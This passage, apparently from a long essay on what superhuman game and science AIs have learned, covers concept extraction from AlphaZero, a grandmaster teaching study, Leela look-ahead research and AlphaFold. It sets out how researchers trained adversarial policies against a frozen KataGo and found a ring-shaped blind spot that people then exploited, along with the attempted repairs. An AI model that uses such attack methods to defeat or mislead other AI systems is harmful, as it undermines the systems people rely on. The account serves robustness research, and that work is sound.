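Finding a vector that solves this problem is weak evidence of a concept. A line of ten positions, with alternatives branching off at six points, gives at most 60 comparisons, and a vector in the main layer the team studied has 16,384 entries. With so many entries and so few constraints, some vector will almost always fit, even if the lines differ for no interesting reason. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known concepts or quirks of a single position, and they used two filters to remove these vectors.

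### Teaching a weaker copy

The first filter checks whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe this concept, roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. Four grandmasters later studied puzzles made from such prototypes.

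The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, the researchers picked the latest version whose top-ranked move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They counted a concept as teachable if the student improved on prototypes it had not seen.

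This step removed 97.6% of the concepts, which the journal article attributes to the 20% rule for choosing the student. For the concepts shown in the article, students that made 50 passes through a small set of prototypes matched the finished program as often as a copy trained for 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play.

The researchers tested students on unseen positions, so memorisation cannot explain the gains. It is less clear that the students learned one particular idea, because those trained on a concept's prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. That would happen if the prototypes were simply better training for chess in general.

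The student's level is another problem. The journal article plots results for a student that had been through 16,000 training iterations. If the two studies count training the same way, this is about the stage at which Kramnik thought AlphaZero still misjudged material. A student that weak has a lot to learn besides the concept. The student also has the same architecture as its teacher, so its progress is little evidence of whether a person could learn the concept.

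### Comparing human games with AlphaZero's

The second filter tests for novelty. Before using it, Schut and colleagues checked which layers were likely to contain anything new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it contains. For example, the activations (1, 0, 2), (2, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 0) have a rank of 2, because the second is twice the first.

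| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the last layer of the main stack, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. A gap also appears at layer 23, which helps choose the move. The team therefore searched these two layers for concepts. They argue that the gap does not come from a wider variety of positions in AlphaZero's games, because the human games span slightly more directions in the raw input.

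That reply is limited because the rank of the input counts simple differences, such as whether a knight ever stands on a given square. It is a poor measure of the combinations of pieces that the later layers respond to, so two sets of games could have the same input rank but very different combinations. AlphaZero's games could also have a higher rank and still lack some directions found in the human games.

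The filter itself scores one concept at a time. It takes the $k$ leading directions from the human games, $u_i^{h}$, and from AlphaZero's games, $u_i^{a}$, and measures how well each set can reconstruct the concept's vector:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

The weights $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are those that reconstruct $v$ most closely from the directions. Each term is the squared error that remains, so a positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct $v$ more accurately than those from human games. Suppose that $v$ is (3, 4, 0), $k$ is 1, and the leading direction is (1, 0, 0) in the human games and (0, 1, 0) in AlphaZero's. The human direction leaves the 4, a squared error of 16, and AlphaZero's leaves the 3, a squared error of 9. The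 novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7.

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. About 24 of every 1,000 vectors passed the teaching test, and 17 or 18 passed both filters.

### What the novelty score measures

Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network. The human set reflects how the network responds to positions that grandmasters reached, not what the grandmasters were thinking. A high novelty score therefore shows that human play rarely evokes a concept in AlphaZero, but it does not show that people could not think of it or never had.

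This can make a familiar idea look new. The games leave out plans that players know but rarely get to use, as well as plans they considered and rejected as too risky against a human opponent.

The filter could also make the opposite error and throw out the kind of concept that the researchers were looking for. Suppose a grandmaster reaches a position where a brilliant plan is available and doesn't notice it. AlphaZero's network may detect the plan, in which case its activations would include the concept behind it. The filter would then count that concept as part of human play because the position came from a human game.

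The comparison may also slightly favour AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues fitted the vectors to positions from AlphaZero's games. The vectors might therefore match directions from those games a little better, whatever concepts they represent. The 72.9% pass rate would be more informative alongside the rate for vectors that represent familiar concepts, such as the pair of bishops.

Schut and colleagues chose a numerical score partly because judging novelty by eye is subjective. Any description of a new chess idea uses words for old ones, such as sacrifice or weakness, so it will tend to sound familiar. To help interpret their vectors, they built a graph linking the discovered concepts to ones that people had labelled. One concept was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links help relate the concept to human chess, but they also fit the view that many new ideas are new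 combinations of known ones.

### Do the directions affect play?

None of these steps tests whether changing AlphaZero's activations changes its moves. The search statistics show which line AlphaZero preferred, and the vector only summarises how its activations differed between that line and the alternatives.

The preprint describes an experiment called amplification. The researchers took chess puzzles labelled with the concepts involved, strengthened the matching concept vector in the network's activations, and looked at how well the network then solved the puzzles. They report the results only as a plot. The main text of the 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, omits the experiment and reports more generally that tests on labelled concepts showed that the method finds good vectors from little data. Because the amplification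 puzzles were already labelled, the experiment checks the method but does not show that AlphaZero uses the new, unlabelled concepts when it plays.

The assumption that concepts lie along straight directions is also harder to defend for new concepts than for familiar ones. The evidence for it comes mostly from linear probes, and nearly all the concepts they have found are ones that people could label. Whether networks store new concepts the same way is an open question that evidence from known concepts can't answer.

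Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$ adds the assumption that a concept involves only a few of the layer's individual numbers. Networks often spread a feature across many of them, so the sparsest vector that fits may capture only part of the feature. Schut and colleagues also look for a single concept behind each plan, though they acknowledge that a plan may combine several.

### Work on Leela Chess Zero

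DeepMind treats AlphaZero's code and games as proprietary and has not released them. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles they used with the grandmasters, but nobody outside the company can rerun the extraction on the same network. Outside researchers have mostly used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

Their main finding so far concerns look-ahead. McGrath and colleagues had already seen signs of it in AlphaZero when they examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured in an exchange. The network seemed to account for the coming capture, whereas Stockfish leaves such captures to its search.

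*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tests whether Leela's policy network looks ahead when it runs without tree search. The network is a transformer that handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles each word, so researchers can alter the activations for a single square. In activation patching, they run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version of it, then copy activations from one run into the other. If patching a square changes the network's choice of move, the information stored there mattered. The researchers used a weaker chess model to generate the altered positions automatically. They conclude that Leela has learned to look ahead in certain positions.

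*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues this work on a version of Leela with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Leela normally receives earlier positions as well as the current one. Both studies use a version retrained to take only the current position as input, because altered positions are much easier to construct without a matching history.

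Looking ahead is an ordinary human skill, so this is not a superhuman concept. But a network that can look ahead internally might calculate a surprising move even with the tree search turned off, which makes turning off the search a weaker version of an already rough check.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also studies Leela, building on Schut and colleagues' method. It keeps their idea of explaining a plan by comparing lines from the search, but replaces the separate optimisation problem for each concept with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of features and is designed to favour those that differ between the activations being compared. This makes it easier to describe a plan as a mixture of several concepts. But a feature that separates good lines from bad ones may, like AlphaZero's imbalance score, play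 no direct part in choosing the move.

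## Whether grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people 13 of the concepts that had passed both filters. The four participants, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, are all grandmasters, the highest title in chess, and rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Each has won a world title, counting the women's and blitz (very fast chess) championships, although Gukesh won his only in December 2024, after the study. Kramnik had co-written the earlier study of AlphaZero's network, so at least one of the four already knew the program's play well.

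In the study's first phase, each player chose a move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the player studied the same positions with AlphaZero's calculated lines. In the third, the player chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. No two players studied the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake.

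The players worked at home, with two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. The second phase, the lesson, gave them about four or five minutes per position. It included no explanation in words, and the players were not told which positions belonged to the same concept. The researchers modelled it on the way chess coaches set puzzles around a theme.

The preprint reports the scores as percentages. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the counts, without names. The last row below is the sum of those counts.

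| Player | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which fits 7 of 16 puzzles. The 6-percentage-point improvement reported for that player in the journal article also fits 16 puzzles better than 15. The choice between 15 and 16 changes the total by only one point.

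### How much the scores can show

If the 103 answers were independent, the 22-point gain would have a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points. Answers on the same concept are probably correlated, so the real uncertainty is likely larger.

The journal article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept (11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts) with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. With that split, the standard error is smallest if the 11 extra puzzles came from five gains of two, three gains of one and two losses of one. Even then it is 0.32, which puts the gain 2.7 standard errors above zero. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

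The larger problem is that something other than the concepts could have raised the scores. The players had already spent two hours on puzzles of this kind, and there was no comparison group to show what practice alone would do. They had also seen a dozen or more solutions in which the obvious move was often wrong, so they had good reason to distrust it in the next set, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are arguably harder to prime than weaker players. But players solving a puzzle know that the position contains a surprising move, which they don't know in a real game.

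A control would have been easy to design. A second group could have spent the hour on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as in the teaching test on the weaker copy of AlphaZero, or each player could have taken the final test on another player's concepts.

The before and after puzzles were also different. The researchers assigned them to phases at random, which prevents a systematic bias. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set can easily be harder than the other. This may explain some of the variation between players. Player 1, who solved none of the first 12, may have been given a hard set.

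The figure of eight concepts out of 13 also can't be used to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn, because the researchers had kept only concepts that the weaker copy could learn. They did not test whether the players remembered the ideas weeks later or won more games. The journal article calls the study a proof of concept and says that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

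The scores from before the lesson have received less attention, but they help show how new the concepts were. The filters had marked all 13 concepts as new to human play, yet the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move, with acceptable reasoning, in a quarter of the puzzles without any teaching. Player 4 did so in six of 16. Solving one puzzle doesn't prove that a player understands the concept behind it, but people could clearly find some applications of these concepts on their own.

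### A bishop move that provokes a weakness

On one concept, a grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The concept appears in a position just before White's ninth move. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3 (column e, third row from White's side), which brings a piece into play and helps control the centre, but AlphaZero put it on g5.

Black can chase the bishop away from g5 by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. This is the position the grandmaster would have reached, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6, so AlphaZero has in effect given Black a free move.

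That free move hurts Black because it can lead to the following sequence. Black castles, moving the king into the corner behind its pawns. The players exchange knights on d4, Black recaptures with a pawn, and White's queen takes that pawn. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a line from Black's bishop to White's queen. Almost any player would move the queen, but AlphaZero captures the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop take the queen, and then takes the bishop.

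Players usually count a queen as nine points, a knight or bishop as three and a pawn as one. Over the whole sequence, White loses 12 points of material and captures 10. According to Schut and colleagues, White still has the better position, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing. Black's castled king protects a pawn on h7 but not one on h6, and White has just captured the bishop that could have guarded h6.

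The grandmaster also missed a second puzzle for the same concept, in which White's queen makes a quiet move to d2. In AlphaZero's line, White pushes the pawn in front of its king five moves later and lets Black's queen take it with check. The grandmaster understood the idea after seeing this line, and called the pawn push "not natural".

Both puzzles begin with a quiet move that prepares a sacrifice for long-term gain. The journal article acknowledges that it may not be clear what else unites them or why they form a distinct concept. The player may have learned something from them that neither the player nor the researchers could name, but it is equally possible that the lesson was no more specific than "look for a quiet move before a sacrifice".

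### A concept that did not transfer

Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that a grandmaster did not pick up. The concept is to favour space and active pieces over material and king safety. In the two puzzles they use to illustrate it, AlphaZero's moves are 33.g4 and 18.a4, both pawn advances. An advanced pawn takes away squares from the opponent's pieces and gives its own side more room. But a pawn can't move backwards, so it can never again protect the squares it leaves behind.

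Trading material or king safety for space is hard to learn from a few examples. Players can see a lost pawn or an exposed king immediately, but the benefit of more space may not appear for many moves. They also spend years learning to keep their material and protect their king, and an hour is very little time to learn when to ignore those rules.

The player may also have had good reasons not to adopt the idea. The journal article points out that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while people play to beat opponents who get tired and run short of time. A plan that leaves the king exposed can be correct if every later move is accurate, but a person who expects to make a mistake in the next 20 moves might do better with a safer plan. If learning is measured by agreement with AlphaZero, that choice counts as a failure to learn.

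### New ideas or old ideas in a new order

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a commentary on the chess website Lichess, questions whether the grandmasters lacked a concept. Provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea, and in the ninth-move puzzle there is an ordinary reason to do it. Black would like to attack later by pushing a different pawn to f5, and that push is weaker once the provoked pawn stands on h6. The commentary suggests that strong players often notice the right idea but reject it because they miss one critical move when calculating, which here would be the queen sacrifice. On this account, AlphaZero has the same concepts as the grandmasters but calculates better.

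The improvement in the third phase counts somewhat against this explanation, since nobody gets much better at calculating in an hour. But an hour can change which moves a player bothers to calculate. For example, a player who has just seen several sound sacrifices will spend time on the next one instead of dismissing it.

Schut and colleagues favour a related view. They think people learn strong expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero, which never studied human games, formed different ones. It gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. The ninth-move puzzle fits this view well, since every idea in it already has a name: provoking a weakness, the exposed king, the queen sacrifice.

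AlphaZero's policy network is a set of preconceptions, though not the human ones, and they can differ between training runs, as they did in the Ruy Lopez. If Schut and colleagues are right, most of what the grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero was when to trust ideas they already had. This is the second of the three sources of superhuman ability, rather than the discovery of a new category.

After each phase, the players summarised how they had thought about the positions, which might help to decide between these explanations. The summaries could show whether a player never considered AlphaZero's move, considered it and judged it bad, or misjudged a line further on. The researchers have published a selection of comments but withheld individual solutions to protect the players' privacy.

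They suggest a larger study that lets players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A player could then find out why the bishop shouldn't go straight to e3. Researchers outside DeepMind could run such a study with Leela Chess Zero, but none appears to have published one.

### AlphaZero's influence on elite chess

Players had been learning from AlphaZero's games for years before anyone extracted vectors from it. *Game Changer* (2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, analysed AlphaZero's recurring ideas in detail. According to *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, an article on Chess.com, the book demonstrated that AlphaZero seems to judge unequal trades of pieces differently from Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues later found the same difference inside the network.

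In a 2022 paper, the economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tested whether AlphaZero influenced elite players, treating its arrival as an outside shock. They concluded that at least Magnus Carlsen, the player with the highest classical rating in history, learned and adopted its new ideas. Tyler Cowen's blog post *AlphaZero Ideas* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) reprints their abstract. Carlsen had said in June 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style", a remark that opens *Computers and chess masters*.

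The economists put most emphasis on pushing the pawn on the h column, at the edge of the board. Kings usually castle on that side, so an h-pawn that reaches the sixth row can become a lasting threat to the opposing king. Cowen also lists an occasional queen move into the corner and renewed respect for openings popular in the early 20th century. He notes that weak players had always liked pushing the h-pawn, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. Experts knew of the move but had undervalued it, as they had the split in backgammon and the fifth-line shoulder hit in Go.

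The evidence that the idea spread is weaker than later descriptions suggest. In their abstract, the economists claim an effect on one player, Carlsen, and say that others "may have also done the same". *Diversifying AI* (2023), a DeepMind paper about making AlphaZero play more varied chess, cites their work for the claim that AlphaZero has influenced professional players' style in general. Even for Carlsen, AlphaZero's influence is hard to separate from other changes in his preparation. Cowen doubts that it explains much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019 and thinks the overall gain in the quality of top players' moves was barely noticeable. He would expect a larger effect from better endgame study with ordinary engines.

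Research on large numbers of moves mostly supports him. *Computers and chess masters*, by Bilalić and colleagues (first published in 2024, final journal issue 2026), analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players. Its abstract reports that play improved fairly steadily over four decades, that only the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, and that neural-network engines have not significantly affected the best players "at least, not yet". An earlier abstract by two of the same researchers, *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, used 2.8 million decisions and reported a substantial improvement after those engines arrived. The newer paper's introduction still describes such an improvement, possibly a leftover from the earlier analysis. The newer abstract is probably the better guide, since it presents the lack of an effect as a surprise.

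A lack of improvement in move quality is compatible with Carlsen's account, because a player can change style without making better moves on average. In Go, by contrast, professionals' opening play improved soon after strong programs became available. The most likely reason for the difference is that chess players already had superhuman engines before the stronger neural-network engines arrived, while Go professionals had none until 2017. By the early 2000s, leading chess players admitted that they could not beat the best engines on an ordinary PC.

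## A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Many professionals study with KataGo, the open-source program that Shin Jin-seo played in 2026. KataGo is far stronger than any person, but in one kind of position it misjudges whether a group of stones is alive. Whether a group is alive is one of the first concepts a Go player learns, and people can usually handle such positions within months of learning the game.

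A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it along the lines of the board, so a lone stone in the centre has four. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning it cannot be captured. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played into one while the other is open has no liberties. A group that cannot make two eyes, escape or capture the stones around it is dead, even while it is still on the board.

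These rules apply to groups of any shape, so a ring lives or dies in the same way as a line. But when one of KataGo's large groups closes into a ring around enemy stones, KataGo mistakenly rates the ring as safe while the opponent fills its last liberties.

### An attacker that plays bad Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. The researchers also changed its tree search to predict the opponent's replies with KataGo's policy network instead of the attacker's own. This required running KataGo's network on chosen positions, but not access to its weights.

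The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore began with an early, weak version and switched to a stronger one each time the attacker won more than half its games. Once the attacker could beat the strongest version, they gradually raised the number of simulations, or visits, that KataGo ran for each move, up to 131,072. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and less than 2% as many games.

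An earlier attacker had found a simpler trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker induced KataGo to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules. KataGo had trained under those rules, but the trick depended on them, because two people would have agreed that the attacker's stray stones were dead and removed them before counting. The trick also stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a second attacker, which discovered the ring.

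| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 96% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the restriction on passing in the first two rows but not in the last two. Without it, the attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, so the restriction did not cause the losses. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour to choose a move on high-end consumer hardware.

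In a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the attacker started a small group that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that the team's Go expert thought a player with a few months' experience might find. In most of its losses, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

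More search helps but does not remove the problem. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But attackers trained against deeper search set their traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The researchers picked those five from lost games, so the results do not show how often a search that deep would fail.

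The attacker is a poor player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 public games on the KGS server, where its rank settled around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In those games it predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo's, which may have made it lose more often. Still, a program that loses to beginners cannot be beating KataGo by being better at Go in general.

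### A strategy that people could copy

Other programs have the same weakness. The attacker, with no further training and still predicting KataGo's replies, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best professionals almost never beat either program at the settings used.

People used the attacker's strategy against other Go programs much more successfully than the attacker did. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games. He ranked one level below the top amateur grade, according to American Go E-Journal's *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023). He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server, and Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he had no computer help during play. He also beat KataGo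 and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.

He even won after giving the KGS program nine handicap stones. A professional given nine stones would expect to beat any opponent. With only two stones, even Shin Jin-seo lost one of his games against KataGo.

This is a clear case of a person learning an idea from a machine. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the weakness before, though KataGo had been in public use for years. Pelrine learned it from game records and applied it in new games against several programs. There was no comparison group, but other players have since done the same against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and others. But they learned a fact about Go programs, and the same plan would fail against a human beginner.

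### Why a ring might cause trouble

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that its network uses a local method to determine whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large rings. The network is convolutional, so each layer updates a point on the board mainly from nearby points, and information about a long group has to travel from stone to stone.

A toy example, with an invented method and numbers, shows how that could go wrong. Suppose that eight stones form a line and that each touches one liberty of its own. In each round, every stone adds its own liberty to the count it received from the left and sends the result to the right, and it does the same in the other direction. Its total is its own liberty plus the latest counts from both sides. Once the counts have traveled the length of the line, every stone has the correct total of eight. If the eight stones form a ring, the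 counts never reach an end and keep growing. After ten rounds, each stone has counted its own liberty, ten from the left and ten from the right, for a total of 21. The method works for every group without a loop, so the flaw would seldom cause a loss in ordinary games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the weakness came from the convolutional design. They trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can affect each other within a single layer. The program reached the level of top professionals, but an attacker adapted to it still used rings to win 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The program also misjudged a ring on an 11×11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel. A much deeper transformer might do better, but the weakness can occur without convolution. Tseng and colleagues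 suspect that it comes from self-play, which can leave gaps of the kind Tesauro warned about.

They also write that Go programs fail to represent the ring as a feature, but the evidence from inside KataGo is more complicated. Wang and colleagues compared its activations on a ring with those on a position where a one-stone difference broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few groups differed sharply at layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same groups. The network may therefore detect the ring but still evaluate the position incorrectly. Settling this would require intervening on those activations.

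### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with rings already on the board. He later added rings that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that ran only 32 visits per move. The researchers then trained new attackers against successive versions of KataGo, mostly by continuing to train old ones.

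| KataGo version | Wins by the new attacker at 4,096 visits | Wins at deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The rising figures after May 2023 show that the repair had not worked. They do not mean that KataGo got worse, because each attacker had a different amount and course of training. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the December 2023 attacker to KataGo's training, and that attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. The last row gives the result for a later attacker with a bigger, more oblong ring.

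Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that has nothing to do with rings. Go forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. One attacker set up a corner in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rule then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This tactic revived a dead group and won 91% of games at 512 visits, even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The attack did poorly against deeper search and failed in all 200 games after the February 2024 change.

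In another experiment, the team alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, which made attacks harder but did not end them. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. Each defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on. But the ninth attacker still won 42% of games against the ninth defender at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had never played the earlier defenders used less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

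Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of different attacks might solve the problem, but finding those attacks takes most of the computing power.

KataGo's public training run was still going in 2026. The project began releasing larger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because their modified software could not yet run them. No comparable attack on a later network seems to have been published, so it isn't known whether rings still defeat the current version. People could still exploit some of the repaired networks. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website of game records, includes a win by Pelrine over the December 2023 version, although KataGo played that game without search.

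### Human illusions and rare positions

KataGo beats every professional in ordinary play but lacks the general concept of a living group that beginners have. It has learned a substitute that matches this concept in nearly all the positions self-play produces. A probe trained on ordinary games might therefore predict "alive" or "dead" from KataGo's activations almost perfectly without revealing the problem with ring-shaped groups. The probes used on AlphaZero could miss a similar fault in a concept such as king safety.

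Human experts have had illusions too, such as backgammon players' long belief in slotting and the old chess judgment of two bishops against a knight. But those mistakes were hard for anyone to see, while ordinary Go players see the danger to a ring at once.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that makes this comparison precise. A program is "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could not improve its result by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. An improvement counts only if the person does better reliably and on purpose. Every version they tested fails, because an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the few stones inside the ring. The standard favors people in one way, because the observer chooses when they take over, and a player suddenly asked to do so may guess that something is wrong. But nobody prompted the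 players in the public games on KGS, and the attacker still ended up with a beginner's rank.

The comparison between people and Go programs is uneven, however, because nobody can train an attacker for a million games against a human professional whose play never changes. Such an attacker might find blunders that look just as absurd. The experiments show that people don't share this particular blind spot, but people may have comparable ones.

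The repairs provide stronger evidence. KataGo learned to handle each kind of ring in the nine rounds and then lost to the next, so it was learning particular rings rather than the rule that covers them. To a person, the rings were minor variations, and a player who could beat one could almost certainly beat them all.

Rings are so rare that misjudging them hardly affects a program's strength against ordinary opponents. Training KataGo to defend against them even weakened its normal play. After nine rounds, it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the version it started from. The transformer program became more vulnerable to rings as it became stronger, so training for strength did not correct the fault.

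But how rare a position is depends on the opponent. Rings almost never arise when both players are trying to play well, and they arise in nearly every game against the attacker. Rarity in training cannot be the whole explanation, since the attacker's games made up 18% of the defenders' training. Training on a wider variety of rings might still have worked, because each attacker kept to its own narrow style.

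Players who review games with KataGo will seldom encounter this fault. But if a large ring of stones forms, KataGo may give a 99% chance of winning to the side that is about to lose the ring.

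## What protein models encode

Nobody can see a protein's shape from its chemical formula the way a Go player can see that a large ring of stones is about to be captured. So when a program predicts the shape correctly, people have no quick way to tell whether it has learned something general or, like KataGo, a substitute that works in ordinary cases.

### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can be slow and expensive. The folding problem is to predict the shape from the order alone.

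According to Anfinsen's dogma, a protein chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. In principle, a computer with an accurate formula for that energy could compare shapes and pick the lowest. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) gives two reasons why this is hard. It is difficult to write an accurate formula that a computer can evaluate quickly, and even a perfect formula would leave an astronomical number of shapes to search. Rosetta, a long-established program, takes this approach with an energy formula that scientists designed by hand.

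### Positions that change together

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, presented AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program whose predictions often come close to the accuracy of experiments. It uses evolution to narrow the search. Given a protein, the program looks up related sequences, such as the versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a table known as an alignment. Suppose that a family has five known members, each six amino acids long. (The sequences are invented, and real proteins are usually far longer.)

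| Species | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | M | K | L | G | E | A |
| Frog | M | K | V | G | E | S |
| Trout | M | E | L | G | K | A |
| Fly | L | E | L | G | K | S |
| Yeast | M | E | V | G | K | A |

Each letter stands for an amino acid. K carries a positive charge and E a negative one, and opposite charges attract. Whenever one of positions 2 and 5 is K, the other is E, probably because the two positions touch in the folded protein. A mutation that put two like charges next to each other would weaken the protein, and a matching mutation at the other position would repair it. Positions 1, 3 and 6 also vary, but their changes don't correlate with changes at any other position.

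Five sequences would be weak evidence. The mouse and the frog could have inherited both changes from a common ancestor, and two positions can also vary together because both touch a third. With large and varied families, statistical methods can distinguish these cases from direct contact, and biologists were using them to find contacts by 2011. Biologists therefore knew before AlphaFold 2 that positions which change together tend to touch. The program makes much better use of this idea, and its accuracy drops considerably without the alignment.

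### A learned energy function

AlphaFold might only convert sequence alignments into predicted contacts between residues. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this by checking whether, without an alignment, it could still estimate how accurate a proposed protein structure is.

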